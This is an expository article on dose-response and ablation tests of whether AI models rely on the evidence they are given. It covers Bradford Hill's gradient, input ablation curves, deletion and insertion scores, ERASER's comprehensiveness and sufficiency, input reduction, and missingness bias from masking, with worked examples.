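# Dose-response tests of evidence dependence in AI models

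## What is a dose-response test of reliance on evidence?

A dose-response test of reliance checks whether an AI model's answer depends on the evidence that came with the question. The auditor gives the model a question and some evidence, such as a passage of text or a medical scan, and records the answer. The auditor then removes the evidence in stages, asking the question again each time, until none is left. If the model relied on the evidence, its answers should get worse or less certain as more is removed. It is much less safe to infer from such a decline that the model relied on the evidence.

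Auditors need a test like this because they can't tell from a correct answer what evidence the model used. A model that answers questions about medical images may pick the right option from the wording of the question, or because the disease is common, and barely use the image. In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on retinal images using two methods. Both taught the small model to copy a larger model's answers, and the second also taught it to lose support for the right answer when a mask hid the relevant part of the retina. On intact images, the accuracy of the two differed by only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then measured how far the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer shrank under masking, and subtracted the shrinkage caused by masking an equally large patch elsewhere. The result, in units of log-probability, was 0.786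 for the first method and 2.023 for the second. Some of that gap is expected because the second method trains for it, but accuracy on intact images would not have shown it.

### The terms, and three claims to keep apart

Evidence here means the part of a model's input, or of its own written reasoning, that should support its answer. The dose is the share of the evidence removed, from none to all. A high dose therefore means that little evidence remains, which is the reverse of ordinary medical usage. The response is what the auditor measures at each dose, which may be accuracy, the chosen answer, the answer's probability, or the model's stated confidence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the chosen answer is still "yes", so an auditor who records only answers will miss the change.

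A model relies on evidence if its answer depends causally on the evidence's content, so that different content would have changed the answer. Removing the evidence does not test this directly, because it deletes the content instead of replacing it with different content.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the forecast. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process and will be wrong about some inputs.

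Three claims are easy to confuse: that the input affects the output, that the model uses the input's content, and that the model's explanation is faithful. In an invented example, a model reads a hospital note, answers "pneumonia", and explains that the chest X-ray report decided the matter. An auditor deletes the note and the model's confidence drops, which shows that the input affects the output. The auditor then rewrites the note to describe a healthy patient, keeping the same length and style, and the model stops answering "pneumonia". This is good reason to think that the model uses the note's content. Its explanation may still be false, because the answer may have depended on the temperature chart rather than the X-ray report.

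If a model relies on an input, that input affects its output, but an input can also affect the output without the model relying on it. Faithfulness is separate from both. If a model ignores the note, answers from what it learned in training and says so, its explanation is faithful even though it didn't rely on the evidence.

A removal test bears on faithfulness only if the explanation determines what is removed. In the procedure Jacovi and Goldberg describe as erasure, the auditor deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. Even then, the inference is indirect. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of models' written explanations examine only outputs, and so measure whether those outputs are consistent with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language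 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process and their substitutes for it rest on different assumptions.

### The gradient in medicine

The idea that a graded response points to a cause is much older than AI. In January 1965, the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave an address called *The Environment and Disease* to the Royal Society of Medicine's new section on occupational medicine. He asked when a doctor who notices that an illness accompanies some feature of the environment may conclude that the feature causes it. Hill offered nine "viewpoints" for considering the question. The fifth was the biological gradient, or dose-response curve, in which more exposure goes with more disease.

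Hill's main example was smoking. Among doctors who did not smoke, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 each year. The rate was 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. These rates are about 8, 20 and 32 times the rate for non-smokers.

The gradient adds to the evidence from the large difference between smokers and non-smokers because it is harder to explain by another cause. If smoking were harmless and some other habit did the damage, that habit could produce the difference just by being more common among smokers. It could produce the gradient only if it also became more common, or heavier, as people smoked more cigarettes. Hill thought that anything so closely tied to the amount of smoking ought to be easy to detect. He also thought the causal case would have been weaker, though not necessarily lost, if light smokers had died at a much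 higher rate than heavy ones.

Hill treated the gradient as one of nine viewpoints that help in judging whether another explanation fits the facts at least as well as causation. He warned that none of the nine can supply indisputable evidence for or against causation, and that "none can be required as a sine qua non".

Later writers have been more critical of the gradient than Hill was. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, point out that a confounder, a hidden common cause of exposure and disease, can easily produce one. In their simplified example, tuberculosis rises step by step with alcohol consumption because overcrowding rises step by step with both. A real cause can also lack a gradient. Allergens may act only past a threshold, and Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, cites research that found no dose-response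 relationship between inhaled corticosteroids and lung function in people with asthma, although the drugs presumably work. Höfler also notes that a curve with *k* exposure levels contains *k* − 1 separate causal comparisons, and that bias in any one of them can invalidate the conclusion about the whole curve.

### What changes when the auditor sets the dose

Hill had to worry about smokers' other habits because smokers choose how much to smoke. In an AI audit, the auditor decides how much evidence to remove and can put the same question to the same model at every dose. Höfler notes that randomised trials suit dose-response questions particularly well because they avoid biases that other designs struggle to correct. An AI audit allows more control than a trial, since no patient can take every dose from the same starting point. Once the auditor has allowed for random variation between runs,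 a hidden common cause is not a serious rival explanation, and the auditor can conclude that removing the evidence caused the fall.

But removing the evidence changes several things at once. It removes the content, which is the change the auditor cares about, but it also shortens the prompt and alters its format, perhaps leaving a heading with nothing underneath. The remaining prompt may also look unlike anything in the model's training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) adds that removing a chunk of text changes the position of all the later text, so it treats the measured change as a continuous score and not as an exact test of independence.

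In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe every edit to a prompt as a "compound treatment", a term from causal inference, because it bundles the factor of interest with incidental changes in the text. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. The same kind of comparison did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it does not rule out every effect. These edits replaced words, whereas a dose-response test removes them, which is if anything a cruder edit.

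Deleting evidence can even make a model more accurate. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 dossiers of genetic evidence and asked whether drug programmes that had completed Phase II trials would advance further. When they deleted the dossier but kept the names of the gene and the disease, accuracy rose from 0.783 to 0.836. The evidence may have misled the model, or the shorter, cleaner prompt may have helped it. The researchers also tried substituting another case's dossier and scrambling the numbers, and accuracy was lower in both versions than with no dossier. Since the substitutes carried little useful information either, the comparison could not show which explanation was right. They conclude that a deletion result alone cannot establish that a model uses the content.

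### One curve, three models

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. A model reads a 400-word passage and must say whether a certain enzyme breaks down a certain drug. The auditor deletes words at random, closes the gaps, and records the model's confidence in its original answer. Because the only options are yes and no, a confidence of 0.50 means the model favors neither.

| Share of evidence removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
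|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (illustrative) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fall from the start | 0 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The curve is monotone: it never rises as more evidence goes. A common one-number summary is the area over the curve, the area between the starting level and the curve itself. If *f*(*d*) is the response at dose *d*, then

area over the curve = ∫₀¹ [*f*(0) − *f*(*d*)] d*d*,

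which is the average fall across all doses. Joining the five points with straight lines and adding up the four strips gives 0.006 + 0.028 + 0.065 + 0.100, or about 0.20. The number depends on how early the fall comes as well as how far it goes. Had confidence dropped to 0.50 at the first cut and stayed there, the area would be about 0.39. Had it held at 0.95 until the last words disappeared, the area would be about 0.06, with the same total fall.

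Summarizing a curve as one number loses information, so some researchers report several. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) measures the immediate reaction to the first removal of evidence, the definite verdicts that persist after the last removal, and the cumulative departure from ideal behaviour in between.

No summary of this curve, however, can tell apart three quite different models that might have produced it.

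The first possibility is that the model uses the passage's content. It is confident because the passage describes the relevant experiment, and its confidence falls as details are removed. If a passage of the same length had reported the opposite result, the model would have answered "no".

A model that takes nothing from the passage could produce the same line if the gaps disturb it. It could have learned the answer in training, but still move towards an even split when it sees broken sentences and, finally, an empty space where the passage should be. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows a similar effect in medical images, where masking unimportant regions can push a model towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible.

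The model may instead respond to the amount of text, reporting 0.95 for 400 words about enzymes and 0.78 for 200, regardless of their content. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that models learn to use text length as a cue from examples in the prompt, on one dataset even when the classes differed by as few as three tokens (words or pieces of words). It is less clear how often they do this without such examples. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in Greek, found no meaningful correlation between a question's length and a model's confidence, but it compared different questions, which is only a partial guide to what happens when evidence is removed from a single question.

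Prompt length alone may also be too simple an explanation for a falling curve. In *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of medical cases with missing information, models tended to judge a case easier to decide when it contained one more relevant fact. Irrelevant text of the same length had the opposite effect on models that answered without a reasoning step. A model that responds to the number of relevant facts but only slightly to their content would also produce a falling curve, and padding the prompt with filler would not reveal this.

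The shape of the curve depends on more than how much evidence is removed. In another part of their audit, Brilli and Georgila blacked out words in the key passage behind 96 biology questions. With 0, 33, 66 and 100% of the words gone, accuracy was 0.990, 0.958, 0.865 and 0.531. When they also replaced the names of genes, drugs and similar terms with meaningless codes, accuracy was 0.990, 0.948, 0.771 and 0.396. The area over the curve was about 0.13 with the names and 0.19 without them, even though the passages and cuts were the same. The most likely explanation is redundancy, meaning that the names gave the model another way to reach some answers, although the codes may also have made the questions harder to reason about.

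### Four families of tests

Researchers apply graded removal in four main ways. For input ablation curves, they remove words or image regions, usually starting with those an explanation ranks as most important, and plot the model's response after each cut. In remove-and-retrain, they make the same cuts in the training data and train a new model at each dose, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to the model. In context deletion, they remove sentences or whole documents from a language model's prompt and compare the answers before and after. In truncation, they cut short a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and have it answer from what remains.

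## How are input ablation curves built and read?

To build an input ablation curve, the auditor scores each part of the input (a pixel, a patch, a word or a sentence) by how much it seems to matter to the answer, and sorts the parts by score. The auditor then removes the parts one by one in that order, running the model on what is left after each removal and recording the probability of the original answer. Finally, the auditor plots these probabilities against the share of the input removed and usually reduces the curve to one number. The model stays the same throughout, unlike in remove-and-retrain.

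The importance scores come from an attribution method, a procedure for estimating how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The simplest is leave-one-out, which removes one word, measures how much the output's probability falls, and puts the word back. Gradient methods estimate how fast the output would change if a part changed slightly. A third method, LIME, fits a simple model to the outputs for many randomly altered copies of the input. These methods often disagree. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the methods gave substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Researchers needed a way to grade the methods, and input ablation curves became a standard one.

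### Pixel flipping

The earliest version worked on images made of black and white pixels, where removing a pixel meant flipping it to the other value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They started from heatmaps, which give every location an importance value, and filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, beginning with the most important square. After 100 squares they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections, and summarised the results with a stepwise version of the area over the curve, which they called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

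AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ *f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

Here *f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) is the classifier's score for the intact image, *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) is its score after *k* removals, *L* is the number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images.

The formula averages over the steps taken, and Samek and colleagues stopped with most of the picture still intact. Two areas calculated this way are therefore comparable only if the researchers removed pieces of the same size, the same number of times. The stopping point can also affect which method looks best. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the curve for Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off.

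### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) remove pixels until none are left and call the area under the resulting curve the deletion score. A low score is good because it means the probability dropped sharply early on. For any one image, the areas under and over the curve add up to the starting probability, so a smaller area under the curve means an equally larger area over it.

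Their insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, most important first. A large area under the curve is good here, because it means a few pixels were enough to bring the answer back.

For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because a blank canvas can create false evidence. For example, if the first restored region is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. For deletion, they painted regions a constant colour instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. With either method, distribution shift may cause some of the change in the response.

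On the ImageNet photograph collection, with a standard classifier, RISE heatmaps beat LIME heatmaps on both scores, with 0.108 against 0.122 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.727 against 0.694 on insertion. But the two scores can favour different kinds of heatmap. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion begins close to the real image while insertion begins far from it, and that spread-out heatmaps score better on insertion because they bring in more secondary information. Its own method did best on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion.

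*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. It also produces heatmaps by optimising these areas directly. A good score is weak evidence that such heatmaps are faithful, because they were optimised for the same test.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each answer. A set of supporting words is called a rationale. If *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives its original answer when it reads the full text *x*, and *r* is the rationale, then

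comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

A high comprehensiveness score means the model lost confidence when the rationale was removed. Sufficiency is easy to misread because a low score is better. It means the rationale alone supports the answer about as well as the full text.

Suppose a model reads "The acting is superb and the ending moving" and gives a probability of 0.96 that the review is positive. One attribution method picks "superb" as the rationale, and another picks "superb" and "moving".

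| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| superb, moving | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Removing "superb" changes little because "moving" still expresses praise, but removing both leaves no sentiment to judge. The longer rationale therefore scores much better on comprehensiveness. The shorter one scores slightly better on sufficiency, and its negative score means the model was more confident with the one word than with the whole sentence.

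Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are each a single point on an ablation curve. Comprehensiveness is the fall after removing the most important words, and sufficiency is the fall after removing all the others. DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, which is closer to a full curve.

On film reviews, LIME's ranking scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, against 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking. A ranking based on attention, the weights a network uses internally when it combines words, agreed more closely than LIME's with the words people had marked, but its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129. The attention ranking was therefore less faithful than LIME's, at least by this measure, even though it was more plausible.

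### Why the order of removal matters

Removing the most important parts first tests the top of the ranking. If the ranking is right, the response should fall steeply at the start. Removing the least important parts first tests the bottom, and the response should stay high through much of the removal. Removing parts in random order provides a baseline for both tests, because it shows how much the response falls when the model loses the same amount of material regardless of rank.

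The random-order baseline matters because ablating almost any part of some inputs lowers the model's score. Samek and colleagues found that ranked and random orders differed much less on pictures of cluttered scenes than on those of distinct objects, and they suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. On one of the scene collections, a gradient-based ranking did worse than the random order. Its curve still fell, so without the baseline a reader could have taken the fall as support for the ranking.

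A ranking can also do well when the least important pixels are removed first and badly when the most important are. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared four attribution methods on a small image classifier and added an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture without using the classifier. When they removed the most important pixels first, the edge detector did badly. When they removed the least important first, the order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. It did well on a test of how faithfully a heatmap describes the model, even though its heatmap contained no information about the model. This happened because an edge detector ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and painting a flat area with an average colour destroys little information.

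### Grading a ranking and auditing a model

Most of the work above uses the curve to grade rankings. The researcher keeps the model fixed, tries several rankings and prefers the one whose curve falls most steeply, so a flat curve counts against a ranking. An auditor uses the same curve to find out whether a model relies on certain evidence, and in that case a flat curve suggests that the model can do without the evidence.

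The curve depends on both the ranking and the model, so an auditor who takes a ranking from an attribution method can't tell from a flat curve whether the ranking was poor or the output didn't depend on the evidence. A steep curve can also be hard to interpret. Leave-one-out ranks words by how much removing each one lowers the probability, so a fall after removing the top words is almost guaranteed. The fall shows that the output is sensitive to something in the text, which may not be the evidence the auditor cares about.

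It is safer to choose the evidence without using the model, for instance by taking the passages that people marked in ERASER. It is also safer to compare the fall after removing that evidence with the fall after removing an equal amount of other text. Lan and colleagues made a similar comparison with regions of retinal images.

Research on language models still mostly grades rankings. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes sentences from the prompts of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and reports that its method beat the existing alternative in all 40 comparisons on each of two sets of tests. This is good evidence that the method finds influential sentences, but not much evidence about whether the models were relying on the *right* ones.

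Even a test that only compares rankings needs to remove the same amount of information for each attribution method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that some versions of the ERASER scores can penalise a method unfairly, because methods that distribute their importance scores differently remove different amounts of information. It proposes correcting for the expected loss of information.

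### Input reduction

Reading these curves assumes that a model's confidence tracks how much useful evidence is left. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that this assumption can fail badly. They used a process they called input reduction, repeatedly deleting the least important words for as long as the model's answer stayed the same.

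In one task, the model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, and the researchers shortened only the question. When they cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. People who read the same paragraphs with the shortened questions scored 31.72 out of 100, compared with 80.58 for people given the full questions.

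In another example, the paragraph described where two American football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, so it was removed first. Without it, no person could have known which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because nothing in training had taught the model to be unsure about a broken question. When they trained it further to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average reduced length rose to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

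The experiment has two limits. The model lost the question but still had the full paragraph containing the answer. The researchers also searched for deletions that would keep the answer the same, so their finding is much weaker than showing that confidence survives any deletion.

Those were small, older networks, each built for one task. Large language models can also keep an answer after losing most of an input, though sometimes for better reasons. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on multiple-choice items with the question deleted, leaving only the options. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly.

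The models' written reasoning suggests that some of this was skilled inference. When a model tried to guess the missing science question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it went on to choose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it didn't. Other correct answers relied on superficial cues. One item asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other three options seemed to belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning only as soft evidence, because it may not reflect how the models chose their answers.

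*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses the recent method closest to input reduction. It takes a prompt containing worked examples and searches for the shortest version that leaves the content of the output unchanged. The search removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and 87.3% for one version of Llama 3.3 70B. It could generally remove more text for larger models, perhaps because they needed the examples less.

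Removing words by a fixed rule gives very different results. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words from questions by grammatical class, at levels ranging from dropping articles and prepositions to keeping only the first 15 nouns and numbers. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell as the removal grew stricter. Most of the models served through an API also produced longer answers. At the mildest level, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question and produced 18 more.

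These results are compatible because a search for harmless deletions will find a sequence that keeps the curve flat, if one exists, whereas a fixed rule deletes useful and useless words alike. A long flat curve from a search therefore shows that the model *can* do without most of the words, but other deletions may not produce the same curve.

Some models are still overconfident. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the correct option in 500 medical questions with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still chose a wrong option with high confidence. The test is an imperfect measure of reliance on evidence, because the questions kept all their clinical details and "none of these" would have been a more accurate option.

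### Do the scores agree with one another?

If all these scores measured the same thing, they would favour the same heatmaps. Tomsett and colleagues checked this on 10,000 images. They first measured how consistently each score ranked the attribution methods from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The replacement colour also affected which method ranked highest. When they removed the most important pixels first, one method came top with an average colour and another with random colours.

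Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the areas from the two removal orders across images. A good heatmap should produce a large area when the most important pixels are removed first and a small one when the least important are removed first, so the two areas should correlate negatively if both measure heatmap quality. The correlations were positive, from 0.11 to 0.77 depending on the method. A likely reason is that both areas partly measure how easily removing pixels disrupts the classifier's prediction for a given image, whatever the heatmap. They tested a single classifier and warn against generalising from their figures, but the sensitivity to replacement values is not limited to that classifier. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from both theory and experiments that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on what replaces the removed parts.

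Some of the disagreement would remain even with better measurement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as they do in the "superb" example. They prove the same for either score paired with infidelity, which measures how poorly an explanation's importance values predict changes in output when the input changes. The proof does not establish how common these reversals are.

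Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that anyone choosing a score must justify the choice based on the setting. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons. Comprehensiveness suits an auditor who wants to know whether the refusal depended on the listed reasons, but the auditor needs sufficiency to check whether those reasons alone were enough to produce a refusal. The same notice may pass one test and fail the other.

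## How much of the drop is caused by the masking itself?

Comprehensiveness, the deletion score and the area over the curve all treat a fall in the response as the effect of losing evidence. But masking can lower the response even when it removes nothing useful. An image classifier is trained on intact photographs, which does little to establish what it should output for a photograph with parts blacked out. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches in a picture of a flatworm. A standard classifier labelled the picture a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they blacked out. These labels are unrelated to worms, but a grid of black squares does look like a crossword puzzle.

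### An information part and an artefact part

To separate the two effects, the auditor needs to know what the response would have been if the evidence had become unknown without the input becoming strange. One way to define this is to imagine filling the gap with realistic content many times over, running the model on every version and averaging the outputs. Let *f*(*x*) be the output for the intact input, *s* the part of the input that survives, *f*(*s*, mask) the output for the masked input, and *F*(*s*) the average over realistic fillings. Then

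*f*(*x*) − *f*(*s*, mask) = [*f*(*x*) − *F*(*s*)] + [*F*(*s*) − *f*(*s*, mask)].

The left side is the observed drop. The first bracket is the information part, the drop caused by losing the content that was in the gap. The second bracket is the artefact part. Both of its terms use the same surviving content, so any difference between them comes from how the auditor made the gap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 from a chest X-ray, and the probability falls to 0.50 when the auditor paints one region of the lung black. If the average probability over realistic fillings of that region is 0.75, the information part of the drop is 0.15 (0.90 − 0.75) and the artefact part is 0.25 (0.75 − 0.50). Such an artefact is plausible because air-filled lung looks dark on an X-ray and pneumonia looks white, so a black patch resembles healthy tissue. A white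 patch might instead raise the probability, which would make the artefact part negative and could hide a real loss of information.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give a reason for using this average as the benchmark. They analysed 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input. For a given population of inputs, they proved, only one way of extending a model to partial inputs is consistent with the laws of probability. It is conditional replacement, which draws the missing content from inputs that match the surviving part:

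*F*(*s*) = E[*f*(*s*, *G*) | *s*],

where *G* is the random content of the gap and E means the average. Independent replacement uses the same formula without the condition, so it draws *G* from the whole population whatever the surviving part contains. If a record describes a four-year-old and the auditor removes the weight, independent replacement will sometimes produce a four-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. Conditional replacement will draw weights typical of four-year-olds. The two agree only if the missing and surviving parts are statistically independent, which is rarely true of neighbouring words or pixels.

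Nobody knows the full conditional distribution of photographs or medical notes, so auditors approximate it. Covert and colleagues show what some common shortcuts assume. For example, filling a gap with the average value matches the benchmark if the parts of the input are independent and the model is linear, so that its output for an average input equals its average output. Neural networks are not linear, which is why a grey square can have odd effects.

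Conditional replacement can make a feature look important when the model ignores it. For example, a model might read only the X-ray report in a hospital note and ignore the patient's fever. When an auditor removes the report, conditional replacement fills in reports typical of feverish patients. Many of these mention pneumonia, so the average output stays fairly high. When the auditor then removes the fever as well, the replacement reports become those of ordinary patients, and the output falls even though the model never used the fever. Independent replacement would avoid this but would create unrealistic combinations of features. Covert and colleagues accept that other ways of removing features may be better than conditional replacement for users who care about how the model computes its answer.

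### What each removal operator leaves and adds

| Removal operator | What it can leave behind | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Clues in the surrounding text | Broken grammar, a shorter input, new positions for later words |
| Blank or mean value | The outline of the removed object | A visible shape, such as a black square |
| Mask token | The number and place of the missing words | A symbol the model may never have met in training |
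| Blur | Large shapes and colours | A degraded texture |
| Generated infill | Whatever the surroundings imply about the gap | New content, which may restore the evidence or contradict it |

Researchers masking text often choose between deleting words and replacing them with placeholders. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in language models' reasoning, uses placeholders because deletion alters the syntax and the model's attention. It replaces a phrase of several tokens with the same number of placeholder tokens, so later words keep their original positions.

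Placeholders work badly if the model has not learned to treat them as gaps. Some language models, such as BERT, learn by filling in masked words, but GPT-2 and its successors learn mainly by predicting the next word. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with placeholders. They then counted how often the kept words preserved the model's answer better than a random set of the same size, so a score of 50% is no better than chance. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, the same attention-based explanation scored 59.8% when they deleted the other words, but about 13% when they used either of two placeholders.

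Masking a letter can also change how a model divides up the letters around it. Researchers who study models of DNA often mask a letter by replacing it with N. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) points out that DNABERT-2 reads common runs of letters as single tokens, and that an N inside a run breaks it into pieces. With 20 to 50 letters masked, the model receives 1.28 to 1.67 times as many tokens. Its deletion curve therefore reflects both the lost evidence and the change in how the input is divided, so comparing it with the curve of HyenaDNA, which does not have this problem, is misleading.

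Blur, by contrast, tends to remove too little. Covert and colleagues note that it fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains, and they don't consider it full removal because the output still depends on the blurred content. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what some photographs showed after blurring the whole image. Blur also distorted their classifier's predictions, though less than solid colours did. A curve made with blur can therefore understate the effect of losing information and also include an artefact of the blurring.

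Infill comes closest to the benchmark, since each filling is one draw from an approximate distribution of realistic content, but it can also restore the evidence that was removed. If an auditor removes the diagnosis from "The scan confirmed ___, and she started antibiotics", a good language model may well fill the gap with "pneumonia". The response of the model under test will then hardly change, even if it depends heavily on that word. An image generator that sees a dog's body around a missing patch can also paint in a new snout. Conditional replacement is supposed to do this when the surroundings imply the missing content, but a flat curve then shows only that the removed content was predictable.

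Basu and Chakraborty used a cruder infill, taking words from other texts in the same dataset and excluding those that gave away the label. They compared it with deletion across seven language models and four tasks. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention explanation scored 86.4% with deletion but 42.6%, worse than random, with infill. On long film reviews, the same model's attention explanation scored higher with infill (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%), perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves so little normal text. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between the two operators, deletion and infill, changed whether the explanation met the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting results from at least two operators and treating the gap between them as uncertainty.

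In many of the other comparisons, though, the operator made little difference. Qwen 2.5 scored 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill on the sentence task. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looked for the word that most affected a model's response to a school mathematics question, once by deleting words and once by blanking the values that the model stores for them internally, which leaves every word in place. The two operators identified the same word for 90.3% of questions with one model and 92.0% with another. However, removing one word from a question disturbs it much less than removing most of a review, and two operators can identify the same word as most important even if they cause drops of different sizes.

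### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues introduced the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that a removal operator causes in a model's predictions. They tested it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels at random, from most to least prominent, or from least to most prominent. They compared two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so the researchers painted the removed patches black. A vision transformer converts each patch into a token that carries its position and can process any number of tokens, so they left out the tokens for the removed patches.

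As the researchers removed more patches, the ResNet's answers concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The vision transformer's answers stayed spread across the classes, as they were for intact photographs. The ResNet also changed its answers rapidly when the researchers removed the least prominent patches first. Those patches are mostly background, so lost information is a poor explanation for the change. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the ResNet's answers had little connection with its original ones, whereas the transformer's new answers usually named something related.

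The bias also made explanations less reliable. LIME has to remove parts of the image to produce its ranking. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and found that the ResNet's explanations matched across colours barely more than random ones would. They then removed the top-ranked patches, as in an ordinary ablation curve, using four orders: LIME's rankings for the model itself, for a second copy trained from a different random start, and for the other kind of classifier, plus a random order. On the ResNet, all four changed the answers at about the same rate. On the transformer, the model's own ranking clearly had the most effect and the random order had little. An auditor who tested only the ResNet's own ranking would have seen a steep curve and could easily have concluded that the explanation had passed the test.

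Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both models, the bias was much milder in the transformer than in the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced it further. But masking can still bias transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, the classifier that missed a visible tumour after masking was a vision transformer with blacked-out patches. The same paper found that built-in support for missing data doesn't always help. XGBoost, which works on tables of data and accepts empty cells, sometimes showed more bias with empty cells than with average values.

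### Calibrating the bias away

Researchers can reduce missingness bias by training a model on masked inputs, but this takes a lot of compute and changes the model under audit. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* instead proposes MCal, a small correction to the outputs that leaves the model unchanged.

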